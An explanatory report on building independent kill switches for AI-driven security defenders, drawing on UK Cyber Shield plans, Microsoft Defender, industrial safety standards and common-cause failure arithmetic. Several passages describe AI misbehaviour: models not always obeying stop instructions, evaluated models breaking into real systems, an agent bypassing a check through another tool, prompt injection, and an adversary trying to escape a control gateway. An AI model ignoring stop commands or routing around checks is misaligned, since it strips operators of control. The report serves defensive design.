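# Independent kill switches for AI-driven security systems

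## What is an AI-driven security system, and why might it have to be stopped?

Organisations protect their computers with software that watches for signs of an attack and can respond, for example by cutting a laptop off from the network, suspending an employee's account or blocking traffic from an internet address. For a long time, a person ordered such steps or wrote the rule that triggered them. In an AI-driven defender ("defender" for short), an AI model chooses the action and software carries it out, in some organisations only after a person approves and in others immediately. A kill switch is a control that ends the defender's power to act, quickly and on demand.

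Nearly every action that protects an organisation also disrupts its work. Isolating a laptop stops it from spreading ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment), but also stops its owner from using it for work. An AI system that is allowed to disable an intruder's account can also disable the finance director's. If the system quickly acts against many wrong targets, the people responsible for the network need a way to stop it.

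Some defensive AI has no such authority. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents its work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence. The work covers three uses of AI: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. An emergency stop matters most for automated response, but an agent that hardens systems by installing patches also changes live machines and can break them.

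### Who decides and who acts

Endpoint protection is the oldest kind of automated defence still in wide use. It relies on a program called a sensor, which runs on an endpoint, meaning any machine on the network, such as a laptop or a server. The sensor inspects files and running programs and blocks anything that matches a known attack or that a trained model scores as malicious. It applies the vendor's rules and models, usually acting on its own machine within moments, and nobody at the organisation decides each case.

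An automated response playbook is a written procedure turned into software. If an alert of a certain type arrives above a certain severity, the playbook disables the account, blocks the address and opens a ticket. The organisation's own engineers chose these steps weeks or years earlier, when they wrote the rule. The software acts across many systems at once. The same alert always produces the same steps, so engineers can read a playbook in advance and work out what it will do. If a rule contains a mistake, the software repeats it every time the rule runs.

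AI agents are the newest tools in the security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's alerts and responds to them. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that connects the model to tools, accounts and data. The model receives an alert, retrieves more information, and selects its next step from the available tools. No one sets the order of these steps in advance. People still decide which tools the harness provides and which of them need approval, but the model selects each action as it works, based on text that may include words an attacker wrote.

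Some products do not fit any one of these descriptions. Microsoft describes automatic attack disruption, a function of its Defender product, as an ensemble of purpose-built models and detectors. The models select a target and software acts on that selection, although the function is not a conversational agent.

### One alert, from sensor to effect

Suppose a company has 5,000 machines, each running a vendor's sensor. The AI defender's model and harness run on the vendor's cloud, and from there the defender can isolate machines, disable accounts and change firewall rules. The company lets it do this without approval because only one analyst is on duty at night. Staff supervise the defender through the vendor's web console and log in with their ordinary company accounts.

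At 02:10 a laptop in the accounts department starts renaming hundreds of files. The sensor records the activity and sends it to the vendor's cloud, where detection software raises an alert. The harness adds the alert to the model's input, along with who owns the laptop and what ran on it in the last hour. The model may first output a lookup request, for instance for other machines where the same account is active. The harness runs the lookup and returns the result. After a few such rounds, the model outputs a request to isolate the laptop.

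So far the model has only produced text, and nothing has changed on the company's network. The harness then checks that isolation is among the permitted tools, attaches the credentials that the company granted to the defender, and sends a structured message (the tool call) that names the action and the machine. The sensor on the laptop receives the message and drops every network connection except the one to the vendor. Even if the model went offline a second later, the laptop would remain isolated until somebody released it.

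Microsoft's product works similarly but without a language model. According to an early account of attack disruption, reproduced by D365 Hub, the software first correlates signals from endpoints, identities, email and cloud applications. It then traces the malicious activity to the machines and accounts responsible and triggers actions against them, such as suspending a user.

### What deployed defenders may do

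Automatic action is already an ordinary feature of security products. Microsoft says that when Defender detects a human-operated attack on a device, it immediately contains the device and the user accounts on it. Microsoft says that, with the right connectors, Defender can also act on outside platforms such as Okta, a widely used login service, and Amazon's cloud, though this feature is in preview.

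In May 2026 Microsoft added a preview of automatic isolation to Defender. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Defender can now automatically isolate compromised devices during active attacks*, the feature disconnects a compromised workstation from most network traffic but keeps its link to Defender, so that operators can review the case and release the machine. Containment, by contrast, makes other machines block traffic to and from the suspect one, so it works even if the suspect machine is switched off. Isolation has to reach the suspect machine itself, and if that machine is offline, Defender keeps retrying for up to three days, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*. An isolation order issued on Monday can therefore take effect on Wednesday, when an employee opens a laptop, so anyone stopping the system has to consider orders that are still pending.

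How many organisations allow this is harder to establish, because survey results differ widely. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents use agentic AI in their security tools. Turner (2026), in *Only 6% of CISOs Have Deployed Agentic AI in Security Operations*, reported that only 6% of the 650 chief information security officers surveyed for Cisco's subsidiary Splunk had deployed it in security operations. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but a gap that wide suggests that respondents understand "agentic" differently, and Darktrace suspects that some of them misidentify the AI they own.

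Survey questions about what AI is authorised to do are more useful than questions about labels. Darktrace, which has an interest in the answer because it sells autonomous response, also asked respondents what AI may do in their operations centres. Of those respondents, 14% said it may act independently, including some remediation, 70% said it may act with human approval, and 13% said it only recommends. The answers varied with rank, with 18% of chief information security officers reporting independent action but only 9% of the threat analysts who work with the tools. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 39% of practitioners were using AI for automated incident response, while 7% of those with AI deployments called theirs fully autonomous.

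So unapproved action looks like a minority practice. These figures may well be too low, though, because a firm whose endpoint product automatically contains devices might not count that as "AI acting independently". Human approval is not a complete safeguard either, because the person who approves depends heavily on what the system reports. About two thirds of Bromiley's practitioners said that AI guidance had sent them in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, 9% of them more than twenty times. Only 17% tracked the false-positive rate as a formal measure of their AI's performance, and teams that don't track it will have trouble noticing when it rises.

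### Cyber Shield: what is planned

The British government intends to go much further. In May 2026, GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, confirmed that it had a blueprint for a national defence system that uses AI agents. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* lists energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services among the sectors the system would protect. The NCSC published an outline of the system, called Cyber Shield, on 7 July. "Red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the systems, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

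The outline names six functions, which Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* sets out:

- agents reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes to live systems at scale;
- a secure way for agents to cooperate, either under the authority of single organisations or in national operations on behalf of the UK;
- automated discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities;
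- detection and containment that draw on insight from other organisations;
- scans of critical internet addresses to gauge national exposure;
- rapid mitigation across the country, such as blocking a known malicious domain.

Little of this exists. The Record reported that automated scanning of British networks exists in some form but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not, and the NCSC said that some functions need significant progress in research. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, by November the plan had become a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies the core platform and data and industry builds the defensive tools.

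The second function matters for emergency stops because a blue agent inside a water company might act on the company's authority one day and as part of a national operation the next, within limits that the owner, a government body or a regulator has set. The company would want its switch to work in both cases. The published accounts of the plan promise owners control but don't describe how an owner would stop an agent.

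The argument for giving agents this authority is speed. The NCSC argues that attackers with AI can cut reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes, and that a defence that waits for people will fall behind. But the agency also said in July that it had "not yet seen fully autonomous attacks" across a complete intrusion in real systems, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). In the same article, Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio doubted that most of the organisations concerned could defend at machine speed, given their old infrastructure and slow patching.

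Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in September that agentic defence is not ready for organisations to rely on (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He offered a framework for judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The advice is to begin with the lowest-risk tasks, which often means advising a human without changing the system. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon thinks researchers still need ways to prove that a supposedly low-risk action really is one.

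### Reasons for an emergency stop

The most obvious reason to stop an AI-driven security system is that it may take a mistaken action on a large scale. Chismon observed that an attack that goes wrong usually just fails, whereas a defensive action affects the live system it is meant to protect. A patch can take down the remote-access service, and a firewall rule can break a business function. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout made the same point in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, and thought the danger was greatest for medical, public-sector and industrial control systems.

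Vendors answer with accuracy figures, but these averages cover errors that occur separately and don't show what happens when one fault makes every judgement wrong at once. Microsoft, as quoted by trackr.live, states a confidence level of 99% or higher for Defender's containment actions. If this means that 99 of every 100 actions are justified, a system that takes 300 actions during a bad night would make about three mistakes, which an analyst could quickly reverse.

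Bad data and bad updates have often caused security systems to fail. In April 2010, McAfee distributed an antivirus update that misidentified a core Windows XP file as a virus, and its software quarantined the file on customers' machines around the world. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's endpoint sensor crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. On 18 November 2025, an oversized data file for a bot-detection system triggered an outage at Cloudflare. No language model chose the harmful action in any of these cases. The McAfee case is the nearest precedent for a security system that isolates healthy machines, because its software took a protective action against the wrong target. In the other two, the protective software itself failed and disrupted other systems.

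An attacker can also use the security system against its owner. Someone who can't disable accounts directly may be able to make them look compromised so that the system disables them. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reported a warning from a SANS Institute research paper that, under certain conditions, an attacker could use the new Defender function to disable all user accounts. Organisations can exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment, but Microsoft advises against this because exemptions weaken the protection. Language-model agents add the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email or a file name.

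An agent may also pursue its task beyond its limits. Martin writes that in the summer of 2026, AI models from four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) got into real systems while evaluators were testing their security skills. Most of these break-ins used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials. The models were not defending anyone, so these are not cases of a defender harming its owner. But it is easy to imagine a blue agent, ordered to contain an intruder, finding a supplier's password in a log and continuing into the supplier's network. For defenders built on language models, the case for a stop therefore rests on argument and on evidence from related systems. A company whose agent wrongly isolated its own machines would have little reason to publish the fact, so the lack of published cases is not very reassuring.

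### Kill switch, pause, rate limit and circuit breaker

Several controls can hold a defender back, and people often use their names loosely.

| Control | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | A person's decision | Ends the defender's power to act |
| Pause | Usually a person's decision | Suspends new actions; the defender keeps its accounts and permissions and can resume |
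| Rate limit | Nothing; it is always on | Caps the number of actions in a given time |
| Automatic circuit breaker | A measurement that crosses a threshold | Blocks further actions until someone resets it |

A company with 5,000 machines might want more than one way to limit or stop its AI defender. If a bad update made the defender isolate one healthy machine per second, the whole company would be offline in 83 minutes. If the analyst on duty needed half an hour to notice, decide and reach the kill switch, 1,800 machines would already be isolated. A rate limit of 20 isolations an hour would stretch the same failure over more than ten days, but the defender would then need 15 hours to isolate 300 machines in a real ransomware attack. A circuit breaker that trips at 50 isolations in ten minutes would stop the faulty defender within a minute. It would also let the defender isolate the first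 50 machines quickly in a real attack, but would then block it until a person intervened.

Neither of the automatic controls helps when only a few actions cause the harm. If the defender disables the one account that runs the payroll, or opens a single firewall port that should stay shut, no counter reaches its threshold. Somebody has to notice the mistake and stop the defender before it makes another like it.

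A pause may be enough for that if the defender's software still responds to commands. A pause typically sets a flag that the harness checks before each action. A harness that is faulty or under an attacker's control may never check the flag, and the kill switch has to work in those cases.

Reversing an action is a separate task from stopping the system that took it. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how a security team releases a contained device or re-enables an account from the Action center, a page in Microsoft's own web portal. This repairs the damage one device or account at a time, and the system may isolate the same device again if it is still running.

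Few organisations seem well prepared to stop an AI system. ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people about AI systems in general, not only those used for security. Only 12% said their organisation has a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident.

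## What does it mean for a kill switch to be independent?

A kill switch is independent if the fault that makes a stop necessary does not also disable the switch. Two products from different suppliers can still fail together if both rely on the same login service. A switch can share a building with the defender and still be independent enough if no event affecting the building would be a reason to stop the defender.

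An organisation can test whether a kill switch is independent by listing every fault that would make someone want to stop the defender, then checking whether the stop path would still work under each one. The stop path is everything that must work between the decision to stop and the end of the defender's actions: the people, their login, the network, the software and the enforcement point, where the stop takes effect. Independence is always relative to a particular fault, so a switch can be independent of the AI model and still depend entirely on the vendor.

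Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, defines independence more strictly. Its guidance on control systems describes an independent system as one that acts alone, without depending on or being influenced by other protective systems, control systems or common utilities. Few switches for a cloud service could meet that definition, because nearly everything an organisation owns needs the same electricity and internet. The two-step test is easier to pass because it excludes shared parts whose failure would give nobody a reason to stop the defender.

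### The test applied to one company

Suppose the company with 5,000 machines from the earlier example counts the pause button in the vendor's web console as its kill switch. The button sets a flag for the harness to check. Staff log in to the console with their ordinary accounts, which the company's identity provider handles. This service also checks logins and issues credentials for the company's other systems.

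| Layer | A fault that calls for a stop | Does the button still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It marks healthy machines as infected, or follows instructions that an attacker hid in a log | Yes, unless the defender has already disabled the analyst's account |
| Harness | A bug makes it repeat old orders without checking the flag | No, because the harness has to read the flag |
| Vendor service | A bad update corrupts the alerts and crashes the console | No |
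| Identity provider | It sends garbled login records, and the defender disables accounts that look hijacked | No, because staff log in through it |
| Network | The defender blocks the office's own internet gateway | Not from the office, but perhaps from a phone on a mobile network |
| Cloud host | One data centre fails and takes the console with it, while the response software runs on elsewhere with incomplete data | No |
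| Power | An office goes dark, hundreds of sensors fall silent, and the defender treats the silence as an attack | Only if the analyst's computer and router have another supply |
| Staff | The one analyst on duty gave the defender too wide a permission and trusts its reports | Only if somebody else notices and can log in |

The button works well only against the model's errors, and it can fail even against some of those. The defender is allowed to disable accounts, including the analyst's, so a model that wrongly classifies the analyst as an intruder can lock out the person who would have stopped it.

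A "no" in the last column is less serious if the same fault also stops the defender from acting. If the vendor's whole service went down, the company would lose the button, but the defender would also stop, except that pending isolation orders could still take effect. If an office lost its internet link, the vendor's cloud could no longer send orders to the machines there, although it could still isolate laptops in people's homes. A failure of the identity provider is worse because it locks staff out while the defender can go on acting. Isolation orders travel over the vendor's own link to the sensors and need no company login.

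### Separation in industrial safety

Engineers in chemical plants and refineries have dealt with this problem for decades. A control system keeps temperatures and pressures within their normal range, and a second system, called the safety instrumented system, shuts the process down if they go outside it. The safety system is of little use if it fails along with the control system.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which applies its principles to the process industry. In the first edition of IEC 61511, IEC (2003) told plant designers to consider common causes of failure between the systems that create a need for protection and the systems that respond to it, which is the same comparison that the two-step test makes. A plant that does not build its control system to the safety standard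 must keep that system separate from and independent of the safety system, at least enough that the safety system still works. IEC (2026) lists the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, as current.

As IEC explains it, adequate independence means that neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. Many people can edit a defender's configuration, and an intruder might gain the same access. If that access also lets them remove the kill switch, the switch is not adequately independent by IEC's explanation, even when all the software works.

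IEC also calls for a manual control, such as a push button, that acts on the final elements (valves, for example) without going through the logic solver, the computer that makes the safety decisions. A plant may depart from this only if its written safety requirements specify otherwise. The closest equivalent for a defender is a switch that directly revokes its credentials or cuts its connections. The console button in the example relies on the harness to stop itself, which is roughly like wiring a plant's emergency button into the malfunctioning controller.

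HSE treats every element that a safety function needs, including utilities such as power and compressed air, as part of the safety system, and expects each to be about as dependable as the rest. By that rule, the company's identity provider is part of its kill switch, even if the system diagram omits it.

Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To …* reproduces IEC's explanation of when engineers may treat a plant's control system as ordinary equipment under the general standard. They must assume a rate of more than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), justify that rate, identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures, and keep the control system separate and independent from every safety system. Otherwise the control system itself has to meet the safety standard. An organisation that builds its kill switch into the defender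 has in effect chosen to meet that standard. It would have to prove for an AI agent what engineers normally prove for a simple controller, which would probably cost more than keeping the kill switch separate.

There are practical gains as well. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from an industry group for users of the standards, repeats five reasons for separation from IEC 61511:

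- fewer failures that affect both systems;
- freedom to change and maintain the control system;
- easier validation of the safety system;
- better protection against unauthorised access;
- less analysis to show that the whole design is sound.

The second reason may matter most to a defender, since vendors update such products often and any update might break a switch that is part of the product. The company can leave a separate, simple switch alone for years.

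IEC is revising the general standard, and The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new text of the second part, IEC (2026), adds requirements on common-cause failures; voting on it closed on 13 November. The draft of the first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), clarifies how artificial intelligence falls within its scope. However, it limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance, so it probably won't give designers detailed instructions for building kill switches for AI.

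### The red button on a machine

*Safety of machinery* (2015), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as ISO 13850, sets requirements for emergency stops on machinery. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override all other machine functions without impairing other protection such as fire suppression. It must stay in effect until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. The standard classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that cannot replace guards and other safeguards.

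Much of this suits a defender. One action should be enough to stop it, because a tired operator is likely to make a mistake in a long procedure. The stop should outrank every other command, including the defender's own requests, and should hold through reboots and updates until a person lifts it. It doesn't replace rate limits and approvals, just as an emergency stop on a press doesn't replace the guard. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a maker of emergency-stop switches, quotes another clause, which requires machines with detachable or wireless control stations to keep at least one emergency stop permanently available on the machine itself. A web console resembles the wireless station, so a company that has only the console lacks an equivalent of the stop on the machine.

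But the analogy fails in several ways. ISO says the stop should be designed so that nobody has to consider its effects before pressing it. That works because a machine is usually safer at rest than in motion, though there are exceptions. Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, notes that a vertical axis without a brake can drop after someone has safely shut off its air supply. Stopping an AI defender usually creates risks. If it is stopped during a real attack, the attacker benefits, and any laptops it has already isolated stay isolated. Somebody has to weigh these effects, preferably before an emergency, so that the person on duty doesn't have to.

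A factory machine stands in one place, usually within sight of its stop button, and the factory owns the cable between them. An AI-driven security system runs in another company's data centre and acts on thousands of computers at once, so the company it protects has no single cable to cut.

Unlike a lathe, an AI-driven defender can disable its own off switch. It can suspend accounts, isolate computers and block addresses, and the stop path consists largely of accounts, computers and addresses. The defender could cut that path without any intention to resist, for example by mistaking the analyst's laptop for a threat and isolating it.

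Finally, the safety standards deal mostly with accidents. The draft second part of IEC 61508 sets no requirements of its own on malicious action, apart from those in the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to separate security standards. An attacker who wants the defender to do damage, or wants to keep anyone from stopping it, will look for parts that the defender and the switch share, whereas parts wear out regardless of what depends on them. Failure rates from years of ordinary wear therefore understate the danger from a shared login.

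### Two switches with a common weakness

A company that distrusts one kill switch may add a second. How much this helps depends on common-cause failures, in which one fault disables two safeguards assumed to be separate. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, credits the nuclear industry with leading the study of these failures and dates the industry's first guideline on modelling them to 1975.

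Eight years later, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in the United States gave a clear example. It had two trip breakers, either of which should have cut the power and shut the reactor down. On 22 February 1983, and again on 25 February, both failed to open on an automatic signal. *Issue 75*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), attributes the failures to the same cause in both breakers, excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that received the signal.

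Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times, after about three seconds on the first occasion and 30 on the second. According to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, this worked because the manual command used different relays, although they were in the same breakers. So the manual stop was independent of the fault that occurred, but a jammed breaker mechanism could have defeated it too. Its success also hid the problem. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* reports that the first investigation concentrated on why the operators had acted by hand and did not reveal that both breakers had failed. In later rulemaking, NRC staff supported interrupting power in a technically different way because of the potential for common-cause failure.

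The arithmetic is short. Suppose each of two kill switches fails once in 100 attempts, so that p = 0.01. If their failures are independent, both fail together with probability p² = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that 10% of each switch's failures come from a cause that disables both. Reliability engineers call this share β (beta). It splits p into a separate part, (1 − β)p = 0.009, and a common part, βp = 0.001. The company is left without a switch if the common cause strikes or if both switches happen to fail separately:

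P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp = (0.009)² + 0.001 = 0.001081

That is about 1 in 925, roughly eleven times the probability for independent switches. The common cause accounts for more than 90% of it. Adding a third switch with the same weakness would only improve the result to about 1 in 999, because it would nearly eliminate the chance of all the switches failing separately but leave the chance of a common-cause failure unchanged. Reducing the common share to 5% would reduce the risk far more.

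| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both switches fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 5% | 1 time in 1,694 |
| 10% | 1 time in 925 |
| 20% | 1 time in 484 |
| 50% | 1 time in 199 |
| 100% | 1 time in 100 |

Measured values of β are scarce, and they suggest that engineers have been too optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviews about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It proposes values between 11% and 20% for seven groups of equipment, such as shutdown valves and gas detectors, where a 2013 industry handbook used 5% to 7%. The results varied widely, and some installations had no common-cause failures in certain groups. *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, from the safety consultancy exida, cites lower ranges from IEC 61508 of 0.5% to 5% for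 programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment.

A company can't assume these numbers apply to its kill switches, because they describe valves, detectors and controllers that engineers had mostly tried to keep separate. Two stop buttons behind one login page might well have half their failures in common, or more. The 10% in the calculation is an illustration, and the true figure may be higher.

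The calculation should also include human error. HSE says that designers typically assume an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system, and that exceptional care may bring this down to one in 100. If one analyst must notice the trouble and press a switch that fails 1% of the time, the stop fails about 10.9% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01). Adding a second switch, with a β of 10%, reduces failures very little, to about 10.1%. Adding a second analyst with access to the one switch would cut the figure to about 2%, provided the two analysts erred independently. That assumption is optimistic if both read the same misleading report from the defender.

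### Failure at the moment of need

Vendors usually express reliability as availability, the share of time a service works. A switch with 99.9% availability is out of order for less than nine hours a year. But that average weights every hour equally, while staff need the switch only in an emergency.

Suppose half of all emergencies begin with an outage of a service that the switch needs, such as the identity provider. In those emergencies the switch always fails. In the other half it fails one time in 1,000:

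P(switch fails, given an emergency) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005

The switch works 99.9% of the time but fails in half of emergencies. With 99.99% availability and the same mix of emergencies, it would still fail in 50% of them. If the switch had its own login and no longer needed the service, it would fail in about 0.1%.

Half is a high share, used here for illustration. Even at 5%, the switch fails in about 5.1% of emergencies, roughly fifty times the rate expected from its availability. Drills on quiet days would not reveal this higher failure rate, because the identity provider works on those days.

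IEC 61511 warns that if a plant uses one device for both control and safety, a dangerous failure of that device can immediately create a need for the safety system while leaving it unable to respond. The standard therefore forbids such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. It says designers most often want to share sensors and valves. In an AI-driven security system, the usual candidates for sharing with the kill switch are the login and the console.

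### Which dependencies to remove first

A practical objection is that full independence is impossible, because every switch needs electricity, some kind of network and somebody to press it. Separate equipment also costs money and needs maintenance, and an extra emergency account is another account an attacker could steal.

The industrial standards do not require full independence. IEC 61511 calls for designers to make the likelihood of common-cause failures "sufficiently low". Norwegian petroleum rules, as Hauge and colleagues quote them, require "sufficient independence" between safety barriers. IEC also mentions a principle, accepted in many countries, that operators should keep adding protection until its cost becomes disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

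Industry has moved away from complete separation. The 61508 Association describes a range of designs. At one end, the control and safety systems have separate computers, networks and engineering workstations. In the middle, they have separate computers but share a network and sometimes a workstation. At the other end, one computer runs both. In 2017 the association found that the middle designs were becoming more common and that there were still few fully combined ones. It accepted that combining the two systems may have advantages in some circumstances, but warned that this may require significant additional technical and organisational measures. A company that runs its defender and its kill switch on the same network, but gives the switch its own software and login, would be making a compromise similar to the middle designs.

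To decide where to spend, the company can ask how often the failure of each shared dependency would start an emergency, whether the stop would then fail, and whether the defender could still act. Suppose the company expects its next 20 emergencies to begin with ten model errors, four faults in the harness or the vendor's service, four faults in the identity provider and two in the network. These numbers are invented, but a company could make its own estimate in an afternoon. The console button would fail in ten of the 20, and backup power for the office wouldn't change that because none of these emergencies begins with a power failure. With a login that bypasses the identity provider, the button would fail in six. A switch that the company runs itself, outside the vendor's service and with its own login, would fail in two.

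The separate login is probably the best first purchase because it costs little and can also protect against model errors, provided the defender has no power over the account. Exempting an account that staff use only to stop the defender seems reasonable, despite Microsoft's advice against exemptions. The company has to guard the account carefully, because anyone who steals it can switch off the defence.

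The next dependency to remove is the one on the vendor. A stop that needs the vendor's console, harness or cooperation will fail in many of the emergencies that the vendor causes, and only a switch at a point the company controls removes that dependency. Given HSE's figure of one failure in ten, adding a second person who can press the switch may help as much as either measure. Independence from mains power and the office internet link is usually less urgent, because losing them also weakens the defender's control over the machines in that office. It becomes more urgent if the defender can suspend accounts in cloud services, which it can still do when the office has no power or internet.

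## Where can a stop act, and what does each point leave running?

Operators can interrupt a defender at six points along the chain from the model to the machines it acts on. They can tell the model to stop, end the harness process, refuse tool calls at a gateway, revoke credentials, cut network access or remove power. None of these stops everything, because some of the work has usually moved to other machines by the time anyone intervenes.

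Suppose that at 02:30 the analyst at the company with 5,000 machines sees the defender isolating healthy laptops and decides to stop it. At that moment:

- 40 isolation orders are waiting in the vendor's cloud for laptops that are switched off;
- two sub-agents, which the main agent started to handle parts of the job, are searching other machines;
- a scheduled task on the company's firewall will block a list of addresses at 03:00;
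- a standby copy of the harness, in a second data centre, will take over if the first copy goes silent;
- the defender has a remote session open on a file server, where it logged in ten minutes ago.

### An instruction to the model

The analyst can type a stop order into the defender's chat window. The harness adds the order to the model's input, and if the model complies, its next output contains no tool calls. This usually takes seconds, or minutes if the harness is waiting for a slow tool to finish before it calls the model again. This stop requires the console, the analyst's login, the harness and the model to all be working.

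*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) cites tests that found models do not always comply with such instructions. TechTarget overstates the evidence when it asserts that an agent able to ignore a stop command will ignore it. Even so, a model that usually complies is a poor basis for an emergency control, particularly if the emergency is that the model has misread its instructions or is following an attacker's.

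Even if the model perfectly obeyed an instruction to stop, most of the work would keep running. The sub-agents have their own inputs and don't receive the instruction unless the harness passes it on. The 40 queued orders and the firewall's 03:00 task no longer depend on the model. The advantage of an instruction is that the model can finish a half-made change before it stops. It is worth trying when the mistake is small, as long as it doesn't delay a stronger measure.

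### Ending the harness process

An operator with administrator rights on the machine that runs the harness can use the operating system to end the harness process. This takes effect within seconds and doesn't depend on the harness or the model. In the example, that machine belongs to the vendor, so the company can only ask the vendor to do it. A company that hosts its own harness can end the process itself, provided the defender can't lock its administrators out.

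The process may start again after it is ended. Many hosting platforms automatically restart a program that ends unexpectedly, and the standby copy is meant to take over when the main one stops. The operator has to turn off the restart and the standby before ending the process, or at least at the same time. Sub-agents running as separate processes also continue until somebody ends each one.

A response playbook can keep running after an operator disables it. Microsoft Sentinel, a platform for collecting alerts and responding to them, runs its playbooks on Azure Logic Apps, Microsoft's general workflow service. The service has two types of app, and Microsoft's *Edit and manage logic app workflows in the Azure portal* explains that they stop differently. Disabling a Consumption app, which runs on an engine shared by many customers, prevents new runs but lets all in-progress and pending ones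 finish. Stopping a Standard app, which has its own engine, immediately cancels its in-progress and pending runs. A Standard app can contain several workflows, and disabling only one lets that workflow's existing runs finish.

The portal's button is labelled "Disable/Stop" for both types of app, but it works differently on each. If 200 alerts were waiting for a playbook that disables accounts, pressing the button on a Consumption app would still leave all 200 accounts disabled. On a Standard app, it would prevent nearly all of them from being disabled. Deleting the Consumption app would help, but the service cancels runs only on a best-effort basis, and some may start in the meantime. Microsoft's *Workflow Runs* describes a separate command that staff can use to cancel individual runs of a single workflow in a Standard app. A team that depends on this command should have a script ready before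 an incident.

Restarting a workflow can bring the unwanted work back. Logic Apps saves the trigger's state when an operator disables a workflow, and after the workflow is re-enabled, the trigger fires for every unprocessed item. If 60 false alerts arrived during the stop, the playbook could act on all 60 as soon as it was turned back on. Staff can prevent this by clearing the trigger's state before re-enabling the workflow.

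### A gateway that refuses tool calls

A gateway is a separate program between the harness and the tools. To stop the defender, an operator changes a setting in the gateway, which then refuses every call, starting with the next one. The refusal holds even if the harness and the model are faulty or under an attacker's control, as long as the gateway works and the operator has access to it. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, says staff can also watch gateways for sudden jumps in the rate of calls or for repeated refusals.

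A gateway only works if the defender cannot bypass it. Dobrin and Chmiel, of the company ARYA Labs, point out that two recent products, Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, run their checks inside the agent's own process. Any call that does not pass through the check goes ahead. They recount a case from Galileo's launch material in which an agent in production got past a check by taking the same action through a different tool.

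Their own gateway, the Unfireable Safety Kernel, has to meet four requirements:

- It runs in its own process, and the agent can't change its code, settings or stored data.
- Every consequential action has to pass it before taking effect, and no other route exists.
- It fails closed, which means that the system blocks an action whenever the gateway's answer is missing or invalid. The agent doesn't start if it can't reach the gateway, and stops acting if it loses contact for longer than a set time.
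- Every permitted action leaves a signed entry in a log that outsiders can verify. The operator holds one of the signing keys, so a compromised gateway can't forge a valid log.

A request has to pass four checkpoints before it reaches the kernel. The web server catches requests that bypass the main application, and the application checks every request to a protected function. The third check runs where the software calls an individual tool. The fourth, in the library that the agent uses to contact the kernel, refuses requests locally once the kernel stops responding. Any of the four can refuse a request on its own. If none does and the kernel's policy allows the action, the kernel returns a signed, single-use permission that expires.

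ARYA Labs tested the kernel on a replica of its own production system, an AI program that modifies its own components, and added an adversary trying to escape control. Of 1,000 attempted modifications, the kernel allowed the 296 harmless ones and refused the 704 that targeted the safety-critical core. The kill switch is a setting that lowers the permitted level of autonomy to zero. With the switch on, the kernel refused all of a further 300 modifications, including 91 harmless ones. This result matters most for an emergency stop, because an operator who has lost confidence in a system wants it to do nothing. In a separate campaign of 6,240 authorisation requests, no attack succeeded.

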